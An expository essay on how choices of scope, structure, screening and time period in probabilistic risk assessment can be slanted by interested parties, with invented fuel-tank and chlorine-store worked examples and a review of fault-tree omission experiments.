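# Motivated choices of model structure, scope and scenario boundaries in risk assessment

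## What a risk model leaves to choice, and when a choice is motivated

Risk assessment estimates what harm an installation, a product or an activity may do, and how probable that harm is. Nuclear regulators, chemical companies, health agencies and insurers use it to decide what to license, what to rebuild and what to leave alone. An assessment usually produces a number or a curve, and people then tend to argue about the numbers that went in. They may question whether a valve really sticks only once in a thousand demands, or whether an expert was too sure of his estimate. The numbers that go into a model, such as failure rates, are its parameters. Before anyone can supply them, somebody has to make structural choices, which settle what the model contains and how its parts connect. These include which accidents it covers, over what period, and what the risk is compared with.

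Many people who help choose a risk model's structure stand to gain or lose from its results. For example, a company may want a licence that a campaign group wants the regulator to refuse. People often suspect that these parties influence results more through the model's structure than through individual numbers. Whether they do depends on several things, and it helps to start with what a risk model consists of.

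### A small risk model

The standard definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer is a list. Each line is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

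$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

They disliked the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. Paté-Cornell's 2025 paper on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution still builds on their definition. Two of the three items in each triplet are quantities that someone can check against data. The third, the scenario, is a description, and whoever writes the list decides its length, $N$.

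In this example, which uses invented figures, lorries fill a fuel tank beside a river every week. Once in ten years, the level gauge sticks during a delivery and the driver keeps pumping. This is the initiating event, the first departure from normal operation, where the model of the accident begins. An event tree runs forward from there and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. An automatic shut-off stops the pump 99 times in 100. When it fails, fuel overflows into a walled basin, which holds it unless someone has left the drain valve open, as happens 2 times in 100. Fuel therefore reaches the river with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years. The sequence from stuck gauge to polluted river is one pathway.

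A fault tree runs in the opposite direction to an event tree. The analyst writes "shut-off fails" at the top and works down through the possible causes. The shut-off fails if the float switch jams (0.006), the valve sticks (0.003) or the controller has no power (0.001). Any one of these is enough, so they are joined by an OR gate, and because their probabilities are small, they roughly add. The controller loses power only if the mains are out and the backup battery is flat, so those two failures are joined by an AND gate. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, giving 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Adding the three causes' probabilities gives the 0.01 used in the event tree.

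The analyst also sets limits on the model, called boundary conditions, before calculating anything. This model covers a year of ordinary operation, with safeguards in the state the maintenance manual prescribes and no floods.

The model leaves out a torn hose, a driver connecting to the wrong tank, and the river rising and lifting the tank off its base. The gauge and the float switch might also hang on the same float. If they do, the event that starts the accident also disables the shut-off, and 0.01 becomes close to 1. The mistake in that case is in how the model connects the parts, not in its parameters, since the switch may still jam at exactly the rate listed on its data sheet.

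Kaplan and Garrick had met this problem in criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants. Critics said that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any written list is finite, so the danger lies in the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and gave two answers. First, every alternative to building reactors also needs a risk analysis, which will also be incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot count against one option. Second, the analyst can add a category $s_{N+1}$ for all scenarios not otherwise on the list and estimate its probability. The analyst can always use as evidence the fact that no scenario of this type has occurred yet, since it would otherwise already be on the list.

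Both answers assume an analyst who lists what he knows. All analyses are incomplete, but not necessarily to the same degree, and an applicant may search much harder for the dangers of a rival option than for those of his own. A scenario that somebody knowingly left off the list may have occurred before, perhaps several times. If somebody had a reason to omit a scenario, its absence from the list does not show that it has never happened.

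### Decisions that come before the numbers

Seven decisions normally come before analysts ask for probabilities, roughly in the order below, although teams do go back and revise them. Who makes each decision varies, so the right-hand column gives the usual case.

| Decision | In the tank model | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this tank safe enough to license, or what is the least harmful way to supply the fuel? | The authority or client that commissions the work |
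| Scope | The tank and its pipes, with or without the lorries on the road | Client and regulator, in the terms of reference |
| Hazard list | Overfilling, leaks, fire | Analysts, with the operator's engineers |
| Screening | Dropping earthquakes as too rare | Analysts, under a cut-off from a regulator or a standard |
| Logic | Whether gauge and shut-off can fail together | The modellers |
| Time period | One year, or the tank's forty-year life | Regulation, the client, or habit |
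| Baseline | No tank, the old tank, or daily deliveries without a tank | The client, sometimes the analysts |

Scope here means the hazards, system parts, activities and people that the assessment covers, and screening means removing pathways as too unlikely or too minor before the full calculation. An operator applying for a licence often pays for the assessment and employs the engineers who know the site best, so the operator can influence the choices in every row of the table. A regulator with an earlier decision to defend can influence them too. The probabilities, by contrast, may come from outside experts who follow a set procedure.

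The choices in the top rows have a large effect on an assessment. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a 1996 chapter on how US agencies describe risks, gives several examples. Comparisons of coal and nuclear power in the 1970s did not consider slowing the growth of demand for electricity. Billions of dollars went into calculating the risks of permanent disposal at Yucca Mountain, the proposed US repository for nuclear waste, when many people thought it more productive to assess temporary storage and debate further whether a permanent site was a good idea. Defining the pollutant is also a structural choice. An assessor can study a narrow class such as the dioxins, or the thousands of organochlorine compounds together, which makes chlorine itself the hazard. The chemical industry and campaigners for pollution prevention both have a lot at stake in that definition,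 and each may not be satisfied with an assessment based on the other's.

Scope also covers which harms to count. Agencies typically analyse a few, such as cancer, birth defects or the loss of a species, and assume that protecting against those protects against the rest. The National Academies found this assumption less plausible as concerns extend further beyond human health. In Brazil in 1987, two scrap collectors opened a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and fifty needed treatment for contamination. Judged by those casualties, the accident was local, but the clean-up cost $20 million and the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half, so an assessment that counted only injuries would have left out most of the people affected.

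Screening also requires judgment, though it looks more technical. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst-case accident scenario, which has the highest consequence physically possible regardless of likelihood, from the "worst credible" scenario, which has the highest consequence among plausible scenarios. The choice of worst credible scenario therefore depends on someone's view of what is plausible, and that person may work for the operator.

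### Uncertainty and bias

Risk analysts distinguish three kinds of doubt about a result. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number within an accepted structure, such as how often the float switch jams, and more testing reduces it. Model uncertainty is doubt about the relations in that structure, such as whether mains and battery fail independently or whether a formula for spreading oil suits this river. Analysts can explore it by running rival models. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the model includes every pathway that matters. It is the hardest to handle, because analysts have no rival number to try and no data on a pathway that nobody listed. An assessment's error band usually reflects parameter uncertainty and perhaps a little model uncertainty. A reader who assumes it covers all the uncertainty will be too confident, even if the analysts reported it honestly.

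Bias is different from uncertainty. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic discrepancy between the correct answer to a judgment task, as given by a formal rule, and a person's actual answer. In a motivational bias, which need not be conscious, the desirability or undesirability of events, consequences, outcomes or choices influences judgment. Its examples of motivational bias include contractors who underestimate costs to win a bid, and software developers who underestimate how long work will take even without pressure or incentive to do so.

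These definitions suit numerical estimates better than choices about a model's structure. A jamming switch has a correct frequency, at least in principle, so one can measure the error in an estimate of it, but no formal rule gives the correct scope for a study of a fuel tank. (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt do list biases at the step where analysts define events, though nearly all of them are cognitive.) A definition for structural choices therefore can't depend on a right answer. The workable definition is counterfactual: a choice is motivated if, consciously or not, the person would have made it differently had it moved the result the other way. If the analyst would have left out floods whether or not they mattered to the licence, the omission may be bad, but it isn't motivated.

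### The claim in four premises

The claim that interested parties shape results mainly through structure breaks into four premises.

1. Structural choices can move a result greatly, and by more than the plausible range of the parameters would.
2. Interested parties control those choices, or enough of them.
3. They use that control in their own favour.
4. Reviewers notice a slanted structure less readily than a distorted number.

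Each of these can fail while the others hold. The shared float changes the tank estimate by a factor of nearly a hundred, but some models have many pathways of similar weight, and dropping one barely changes the estimate. A sponsor may pay for the work but have no say over the hazard list because the regulator prescribes it. A sponsor who does have control may use it badly, or may be cautious and use it against his own interest. Reviewers may also be better than their reputation, since an experienced engineer reviewing a model of a riverside tank will ask about floods.

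The argument depends more on the fourth premise than it seems to. If reviewers caught slanted structures as often as slanted numbers, an interested party would have no particular reason to prefer slanting the structure, even if structure had the larger effect. Slanted structures may be harder to catch because a reviewer can check a failure rate against a handbook or the plant's own records, but has to think of a missing branch himself, while looking at a diagram that seems finished. This explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave and needs behavioral evidence.

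Structural and numerical choices are also awkward to compare because the line between them isn't fixed. An analyst who dislikes the flood pathway can delete it or give it a probability of one in a billion, with the same effect on the total. The difference is that the one-in-a-billion figure appears in a table, where a reader can see it and may object.

### Who has the motive

People usually think of a motivated choice as deliberate distortion, in which someone removes a pathway because they know it matters. This usually requires some secrecy.

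Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe confirmation bias as a desire to confirm one's belief that leads to unconscious selectivity in acquiring and using evidence, and they class it as motivational. In risk modelling, it would act largely by influencing when people stop checking. A team would recheck the model for double counting and forgotten safeguards after getting an alarming figure, but would go straight to writing the report after a reassuring one. Even when each correction is sound, this selective checking biases the results toward lower risk.

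An institution can also get a slanted model from an unbiased analyst, through its choice of whom to hire and what the terms of reference permit. A consultancy that always models single sites will do so in good faith for a client who wants the lorries left out. The motive then lies in the hiring, so the counterfactual test is whether the client would have picked this firm if its usual method gave high estimates. *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (2022), by the philosophers of science Harvard and Winsberg, discusses a similar problem. It reports an argument by Light and Lexchin that drug companies keep adverse effects out of sight by running short trials, recording only certain adverse effects and excluding patients who have other illnesses. The doctor who then runs the trial may be entirely honest. In a risk model, the equivalent choices are the time period, the outcomes and the scope.

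Agencies also narrow the scope of their assessments for innocent reasons. The National Academies list narrow legal responsibilities, limited funds for analysis and political pressure among the reasons agencies consider few outcomes. Only political pressure is clearly a motive. A water agency that ignores air pollution, for example, may have no authority over air.

### Signs of motive

Nobody can rerun an assessment with the incentives reversed, so motive has to be inferred, and an interest in the result is weak evidence by itself. In the early 1990s California was spraying the insecticide malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly, which threatened a fruit and vegetable industry worth $2 billion. The state held that the flies had recently arrived on infested fruit and that spraying where people had seen them would eradicate them. Most of the debate about risk started from this assumption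 and concerned the dose that residents might receive. Critics replied that the flies were breeding in the state permanently, so spraying could not eradicate them and biological control was worth assessing. According to the National Academies, the critics added that the state had a vested interest in the theory of isolated infestations, because under it spraying was a cheap way to persuade importers that the produce was free of flies. Even if the critics were right about this interest, it doesn't show that the state would have dropped its formulation of the problem had that formulation been bad for exports.

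An omission alone proves even less, because every model must omit something. People who list possible causes, including experts, produce short lists and believe they are nearly complete, which Montibeller and von Winterfeldt attribute to cognitive bias. A bad structure can also come from a deadline rather than a motive, and still be widely used. Harvard and Winsberg quote a health economist who had to make up a model's assumptions with one colleague in a week. He saw people in a distant country using them, though he had no idea whether they were the right ones.

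Four signs say more than interest or a bare omission, and they differ a good deal in strength.

**Omissions that all favour one result.** People notice this sign first, and it is easy to misread. Leaving a pathway to harm out of the model can only lower the estimated risk, so an honest team in a hurry will make omissions that all make the plant look safer. The pattern suggests motivation only among choices that could have raised or lowered the estimate, such as the baseline, the time period, or which safeguards to credit. If five such choices were independent and each equally likely to help or hurt the applicant, all five would help by chance one time in 32. But they are seldom independent, because one early assumption, such as that the maintenance manual describes what people on the site really do, can settle all five. Motivated choices can also overstate the risk. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt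 count the deliberately "conservative" estimates of some environmental risk assessments as a motivational bias too.

**A change of scope after an unwelcome result.** Timing is better evidence of whether the analyst would have made the same choice had the result been different, because the analyst saw what the wider scope gave before choosing the narrower one. But a good team also revises its model when first results show that it covers the wrong things. It matters whether the reason for the change would have applied before the result came in, and whether the first version stays on file. In Chester, Pennsylvania, an interested party got the scope changed openly. The city, poor and largely Black, already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and other hazardous sites when a company proposed a soil decontamination plant. The state planned to assess only the additional risk from the new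 plant. Residents objected that this left out the pollution they already breathed, and the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to assess the city's cumulative pollution. The residents had a stake in the wider scope, but their reason for it was good and anyone could examine it.

**Departure from the field's conventions.** *Bias and values in scientific research* (Wilholt 2009) defines bias as the infringement of a research community's explicit or implicit conventional standard "in order to increase the likelihood of arriving at a preferred result" (quoted in Ohnesorge 2020, *The Limits of Conventional Justification*). One of Wilholt's cases is bisphenol A, a component of plastics that is toxic because it resembles oestrogen. Industry-funded experiments on it used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen. Another case is vinyl chloride. In a study funded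 by the chemical manufacturers' association, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of the mortality calculation because only the study under review had yet linked them to the substance. Both cases concern what was left out, a pathway to harm in the first and an outcome in the second, rather than a false number.

Wilholt needed conventions because he saw no other purely scientific ground for complaint. How much evidence to demand before calling a substance dangerous depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and an industry scientist can always answer that false alarms are expensive. Shared conventions let researchers trust results they haven't checked, and someone who quietly breaks one abuses that trust. As a sign of a motivated choice, breaking a convention has two weaknesses. The definition contains the words "in order to", so a departure from convention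 is evidence of motive but doesn't prove it. The conventions may also already suit the industry. Ohnesorge gives the example of drug trials. By one estimate, companies leave 95% of first-phase results unpublished, which leads later researchers to underestimate how often drugs do harm, yet a company that does this breaks no convention. Ohnesorge would judge a convention by how well it works. Rats that don't respond to oestrogen are worse for detecting a substance that acts like oestrogen, whatever the custom of the field. In a young field with few settled conventions, this may be the only kind of argument available.

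An internal memo stating that the flood pathway is real and that including it would mean losing the licence is about the strongest evidence there is that the omission was motivated. Such records reach the public through lawsuits, inquiries and leaks, so the known cases are not a representative sample, and the absence of such a memo is only weak evidence that a choice was unmotivated. Records are also far better evidence of deliberate distortion than of unconscious selection, because people don't write down biases they haven't noticed in themselves. The best evidence of unconscious selection is statistical and comes from many assessments with different sponsors. It supports a conclusion about a group of assessors but doesn't identify which of them slanted a model.

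### Value judgments enter every model

There is an objection to the whole inquiry. If every model reflects somebody's purposes, what is left for the word "motivated" to pick out?

Harvard and Winsberg supply the premises for it. They argue that models are adequate or inadequate for a purpose, rather than true or false, and that purposes reflect values. They call the decisions that make up a model representational decisions, and divide them into what to represent and how to represent it. A trial that compares the arthritis drug adalimumab with methotrexate doesn't show how it compares with sulfasalazine, and no fact makes either comparator the correct one. A company may want to know whether its drug beats a placebo, while a patient wants to know whether it beats her current treatment. Harvard and Winsberg define representational risk as the risk of making a representational decision that is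 inadequate for one's own purpose or someone else's, which differs from the risk of asserting something false. For example, the tank model could be completely accurate and still be useless to a town council that wants to know about the lorries.

They also put parameter values in the same category. A climate model may use a deliberately false figure for gravity, one that varies from the equator to the poles, to make up for a force the model leaves out. The right number can therefore depend on what the model omits, so structure and numbers are less distinct than the four premises suggest.

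Sikorski (2024) argues that anyone who admits non-scientific values into the core of research must also accept bias in favour of funders as legitimate, and that such values should therefore be kept out. That remedy seems unavailable for risk models, because someone has to decide, for example, whether harm to fish counts, and measurement can't settle that question.

A disclosed value judgment differs from a choice made for its result. A team that states it counts only harm to people outside the fence, because the regulator's duty is to the public, is making a value judgment. Others can dispute that judgment, but it would stand whether it raised or lowered the estimate. If the team instead tried the model with and without harm inside the fence and kept the version that passed, it chose the boundary for its result.

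The difference matters because it affects how much a reader can learn from the result. Suppose, with invented figures again, that under a structure fixed in advance a safe plant gets a low estimate 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. A low estimate then multiplies the odds that the plant is safe by nine. If the sponsor instead adjusts the scope until he likes the answer, so that safe plants get a low estimate 95% of the time and dangerous ones 80%, the same low estimate multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. It mostly reflects the sponsor's wish for a licence, which the reader already knew about. An honest value judgment that the reader rejects leaves him better off, because he still gets a real answer, though perhaps to a question he would not have asked.

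Disclosing an assumption doesn't remove a motive for choosing it. California stated its theory of the fruit fly openly, and critics were still suspicious. But because the state had disclosed its assumption, the critics could say what would follow if it was wrong, and people could check whether the flies were breeding without first settling the question of motive.

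## How far structure can move an estimate: the arithmetic

Interested parties would have little reason to slant a model's structure if doing so barely changed the result. Arithmetic can partly answer whether changing the structure can shift the result more than changing the numbers put into it, and a small example is enough to show how.

In this invented example, a waterworks stores chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and an assessment estimates how often a cloud of the gas will drift beyond the fence. There are three pathways to such a release. Once in 10,000 years, a small leak gets past both of the safeguards meant to contain it. Three times in 100,000 years, a delivery hose tears while a lorry is unloading. Once in 1,000 years, a maintenance crew opens a pipe that still holds chlorine under pressure. Together, the pathways give 0.00113 releases a year, or about one in 900 years.

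### Leaving a pathway out

| Pathway | Yearly frequency | Share of total | Total without it | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.0001 | 8.8% | 0.00103 | 1.1 |
| Torn hose | 0.00003 | 2.7% | 0.0011 | 1.03 |
| Maintenance | 0.001 | 88.5% | 0.00013 | 8.7 |

Omitting the maintenance pathway lowers the estimate to one release in about 7,700 years, even though every number left in the model is correct. Omitting the torn hose hardly changes the estimate. If $q$ is the frequency of the omitted pathway and $r$ the combined frequency of the rest, the true total is $1 + q/r$ times the reported one. An omission therefore makes the estimate wrong by a factor of three only if the missing pathway is twice as frequent as all the others combined, and most pathways in most models are far less frequent than that.

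Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the American nuclear test Castle Bravo of 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The designers understood the physics involved and had no obvious interest in a low figure, so the case is evidence of how much an omission can matter, but not of motive.

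A party that wants a high estimate can add pathways, including ones that overlap. If a maintenance crew causes a leak, an analyst may count the release twice, under leaks and under maintenance. Overlap usually distorts an estimate less than omission does. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, give the example of a system that fails when any three of its six parts fail, each with probability 0.1. There are twenty ways to choose three parts, and adding up their probabilities gives 0.02. This is about a quarter higher than the exact answer, 0.01585, because the sum counts a failure of four parts several times.

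### Safeguards that fail together

The leak pathway's frequency depends on how the model connects two safeguards. Suppose small leaks happen about once a year. A detector should close the supply valve, and a scrubber should wash the chlorine out of the air. Each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of leaks, the figure in the table.

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause they share, such as a power cut. The shared cause disables both with probability 0.001. Both fail from separate causes with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081, so the total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the earlier figure. As with the shared float in the fuel tank, each safeguard's failure rate is still correct.

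The error from assuming independence grows as safeguards are added. With a third safeguard of the same quality, the independent model gives one in a million, while the model with the shared cause stays at about one in a thousand. The course notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give an example with ten components that each fail 1% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is $10^{-20}$ if they are independent, but about $10^{-4}$ if 1% of failures are shared.

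Engineers call the shared fraction β, and once it is in the model it is a parameter like any other. Leaving the shared cause out is equivalent to setting β to zero without saying so. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) accept that there may be no precise distinction between model and parameter uncertainty, though they treat the two differently in practice.

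The effect of the shared cause on the waterworks total depends on what else the model includes. If the model includes the maintenance pathway, adding the shared cause nearly doubles the total, from 0.00113 to 0.00211. If maintenance is left out, the total rises by a factor of 8.5, from 0.00013 to 0.00111. An analyst who wants a low estimate and has already left out maintenance therefore has a strong reason to defend the assumption that the safeguards are independent. Leaving out maintenance and assuming independence together lower the estimate from 0.00211 to 0.00013, a factor of 16.

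### Cut-offs and splitting

Another possible pathway at the waterworks is a vehicle crashing through the fence into the chlorine drums, with a frequency of 1 in a million per year. The analysts exclude any scenario with a frequency below 1 in 10 million per year, so they keep the crash. But if someone divides it into twenty equally likely cases, by type of vehicle and time of day, each case has a frequency of 1 in 20 million per year, and the analysts exclude all twenty.

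At the waterworks this hardly matters, since crashes make up less than 0.1% of the total. Removing the maintenance pathway the same way would mean splitting it into more than 10,000 pieces. That is more than anyone would draw by hand, but software routinely produces models that finely divided. Programs for nuclear plants turn fault trees into minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. A large tree has far too many to list, so the program discards those below a chosen probability. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from the US electricity industry's research institute, still describes truncating the results for complicated trees this way.

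Epstein and Rauzy point out how much risk an analysis can miss by discarding low-probability cut sets. If a program keeps a thousand cut sets of probability $10^{-9}$ and discards a million of $10^{-11}$, it keeps a total of $10^{-6}$ and discards $10^{-5}$, so the analysis understates the risk roughly tenfold. This error always makes the plant look safer. It can occur without any motive, but someone with a motive could exploit it by choosing how finely to divide the model or where to put the cut-off.

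A good defence is to limit the total discarded as well as each item. Under Drouin and colleagues' rule, each accident sequence that analysts screen out should contribute less than 1% of the final core damage frequency for that hazard, and all the discarded sequences together should contribute less than 5%. The combined limit overrides the individual one, and they say its purpose is to stop people from splitting sequences into pieces small enough to drop.

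The rule limits how much splitting can remove from the original three waterworks pathways, but doesn't prevent it entirely. The torn hose, at 2.7% of the total, is too large to drop whole, but if it is split into three equal parts of 0.9% each, it passes both tests. If the leak pathway is split into ten parts, each part passes the individual test, but together they fail the combined one. Splitting can therefore never remove more than 5% of the total. The rule doesn't help with a pathway that nobody listed, because that pathway is missing from both the discarded items and the total used to judge them.

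### Longer chains and longer periods

Chlorine that crosses the fence doesn't always hurt anyone. One analyst decides that three things must also happen: the wind blows towards the houses, the cloud stays near the ground, and the residents get no warning in time. He gives each a probability of 0.7 and multiplies them to get 0.34. Another analyst lists six requirements, also at 0.7 each, and gets 0.12. From the original total of 0.00113 releases a year, the first estimates 0.00039 harmful releases a year and the second 0.00013. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly three, although the analysts didn't disagree about any probability.

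The longer chain may be better if its extra requirements are real. But if the second analyst only divided each of the three steps into two, each half should have had a probability of about 0.84, so that each pair still multiplied to 0.7. This error is easy to miss because 0.7 looks generous for a single step. Each probability should also be conditional on the steps before it. On a still, cold night that keeps the cloud low, residents may also be asleep and much less likely to hear a warning. And a chain covers only one route to the harm. If the gas can also travel along a drain into cellars, the wind isn't a requirement, and the chain has left out a pathway. The same questions arise for estimates of catastrophe from AI that multiply a long series of premises.

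Nuclear analysts use a crude limit to keep long chains of human error from making a sequence look too improbable. Three errors with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of one in a million if they are independent, but a tired crew that makes the first is more likely to make the others. The guidance from Drouin and colleagues suggests that the joint probability of all the human errors in one sequence should not go below 1 in 100,000. An analyst who wants to use a lower figure to screen out a sequence has to justify it with a detailed analysis of how the errors depend on each other.

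The time period is a different sort of choice, since it can change the headline figure a great deal without changing the hazard. If the yearly probability is $h$, the probability of at least one release in $T$ years is

$$1 - (1 - h)^T$$

For the maintenance pathway, with $h$ = 0.001, this gives 1.0% over 10 years and 9.5% over 100 years. A company would presumably prefer to publish the 1.0%, and its opponents would prefer the 9.5%, but a reader who knows the period can convert one into the other.

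Converting a probability from one period to another works only if the hazard stays constant, which is the usual assumption in these models. Suppose the pipework corrodes, so that the yearly probability is 0.001 for the first twenty years and 0.01 after that. The ten-year figure is still 1.0%, but the hundred-year figure is now 56%, which nobody could calculate from the ten-year figure alone. A short period lowers an estimate most when the danger comes late, and people have disputed the time limits of real assessments for this reason. Nuclear screening rules address one version of the problem. Analysts may drop an event that causes no core damage within a chosen period, such as 24 hours, only if damage would not follow later either, even without emergency measures taken after the period ends.

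### Allowing for flaws that nobody has found

To correct any of these choices, someone has to notice it. Ord and colleagues proposed a way to allow for flaws that nobody has noticed. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let $p$ be the probability in the report, $f$ the chance that its argument is flawed, and $c$ the probability of the catastrophe if it is. The probability that a reader needs is then

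$$(1 - f)\,p + f\,c$$

The report gives only $p$, the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. In one example, $p$ is one in a billion, and the reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times what the report states.

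"Probing the Improbable" estimates the chance of a flawed argument from retractions of medical papers. About 6 in 100,000 papers were retracted, but a statistical model put the rate between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. The paper treats this as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. It acknowledges that the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, so the thousandfold increase is only an illustration.

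They also applied the idea to an argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would not produce a form of matter able to convert the whole Earth. The argument put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound. Two other researchers found a gap after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their repaired version put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger was greater.

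Ord and colleagues accept that an undiscovered error could make an ordinary estimate too high or too low, but they argue that when an estimate is very low, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. For the overall probability to be that low, the chance of a flaw in the analysis multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw would also have to be below $10^{-40}$, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

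The correction is much weaker at the waterworks. Suppose the assessment omits maintenance and reports 0.00013, and a reader allows a 5% chance that it has missed something that would bring the total to 0.00113. The formula gives 0.00018. This is closer to the total with maintenance included but still too low by a factor of six, so general doubt about a model is a poor substitute for finding the missing pathway.

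The formula also doesn't separate structural flaws from wrong numbers. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into inadequate theory, an inadequate model and faulty calculation, and they count wrong parameter values among the faults of the model. They suspect that wanting a particular answer biases modelling, so that a project's advocates tend to find it safe and its protesters tend to find it dangerous, but they don't measure how often this happens. They suggest a second, independent argument as a remedy, but if a sponsor gives two consultancies the same terms of reference, both may leave out the same thing.

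### When the numbers matter more

So far the parameters have stayed fixed, but changing them can also move the estimate. Suppose the maintenance frequency is itself a product of five numbers: 50 jobs a year, a 0.1 chance that the pipe still holds chlorine, 0.1 that the gauge misleads the crew, 0.05 that the supervisor misses the problem, and 0.04 that the gas gets beyond the fence. These multiply to 0.001. An analyst who understates each one threefold lowers the product by a factor of $3^5 = 243$. A reviewer could check the number of jobs against the maintenance log, but the other four numbers are matters of judgment, and data on rare failures are often so scarce that a threefold difference is easy to defend.

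A factor of 243 is far larger than the effect of any omission at the waterworks, but its effect on the total is smaller. Maintenance falls to about 0.000004 a year and the total to 0.000134, almost exactly what deleting the pathway would give. When pathways are added together, understating one can never lower the total more than deleting it, because the others remain. The full factor of 243 reaches the total only if the understated numbers multiply every pathway, as assumptions about wind and distance might. An analyst who omitted maintenance, treated the safeguards as independent and used six steps instead of three would understate the frequency of harm by a factor of about 47. Four threefold understatements that applied to every pathway would understate it by more, so arithmetic alone doesn't show that structure matters more.

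The combined error is so large because all five numbers err in the same direction. If each were typically wrong by a factor of three, but independently and as often too high as too low, the errors would partly cancel and the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 12 ($3^{\sqrt{5}}$). A motive can push the errors in the same direction, and so can a shared source. Drouin and colleagues require analysts to account for the correlation when they use the same data for several probabilities.

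Structure matters more than parameters under fairly specific conditions. If data and reviewers constrain the parameters enough to keep the total within a factor of three, an omitted pathway must be more than twice as frequent as all the included ones combined to distort the estimate more than the parameters can. Maintenance, at nearly eight times the rest, is well above that threshold, while the torn hose could never reach it. Omitting a shared cause of failure matters most when a model multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards and no other pathway dominates the total. When an estimate is extremely low, a flaw anywhere in the argument can matter more than everything in the calculation.

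These conditions concern only the size of the effect. A company that has no say over a parameter can't use it to move the estimate, even if the parameter is uncertain by a factor of ten, and the same is true of a hazard list. In practice, analysts also differ in structure and numbers at the same time. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, found large differences when seven teams assessed the same ammonia store.

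## Experiments on pathways missing from a fault tree

Omitting a pathway from a fault tree does little to help an interested party if readers notice the gap or raise their own estimate of the risk to allow for one. In the 1970s, psychologists began testing whether people do either, using a fault tree for a car that won't start.

### The car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a residual branch, "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

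All three groups estimated how many of every 100 delays of at least a minute, caused by a car that wouldn't start, came from each branch. The estimates had to add up to 100. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. *Facts vs. Fears*, by the same researchers (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), reprinted the task two years later.

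Removing branches from a fault tree doesn't change how often those failures occur, so students who saw a shortened tree should have assigned the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems". The 93 students who saw the full tree attributed 26% of failures to the battery, 20% to the starting system, 19% to fuel, 14% to ignition, 8% to the engine, 5% to mischief and 8% to "all other problems". For the 29 students whose tree omitted starting, ignition and mischief, "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but they gave it 14%. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could see, so the battery's share was 43% instead of 26%.

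These students allowed little for what was missing, as a simple calculation shows. If they had forgotten the missing branches completely and divided the 100 failures among the remaining four categories in the same proportions as the full-tree group, they would have given 13% to "All other problems". The table gives the same comparison for the other shortened tree and for a group of garage mechanics.

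| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other problems" if they forgot the missing branches | If they allowed for them fully | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

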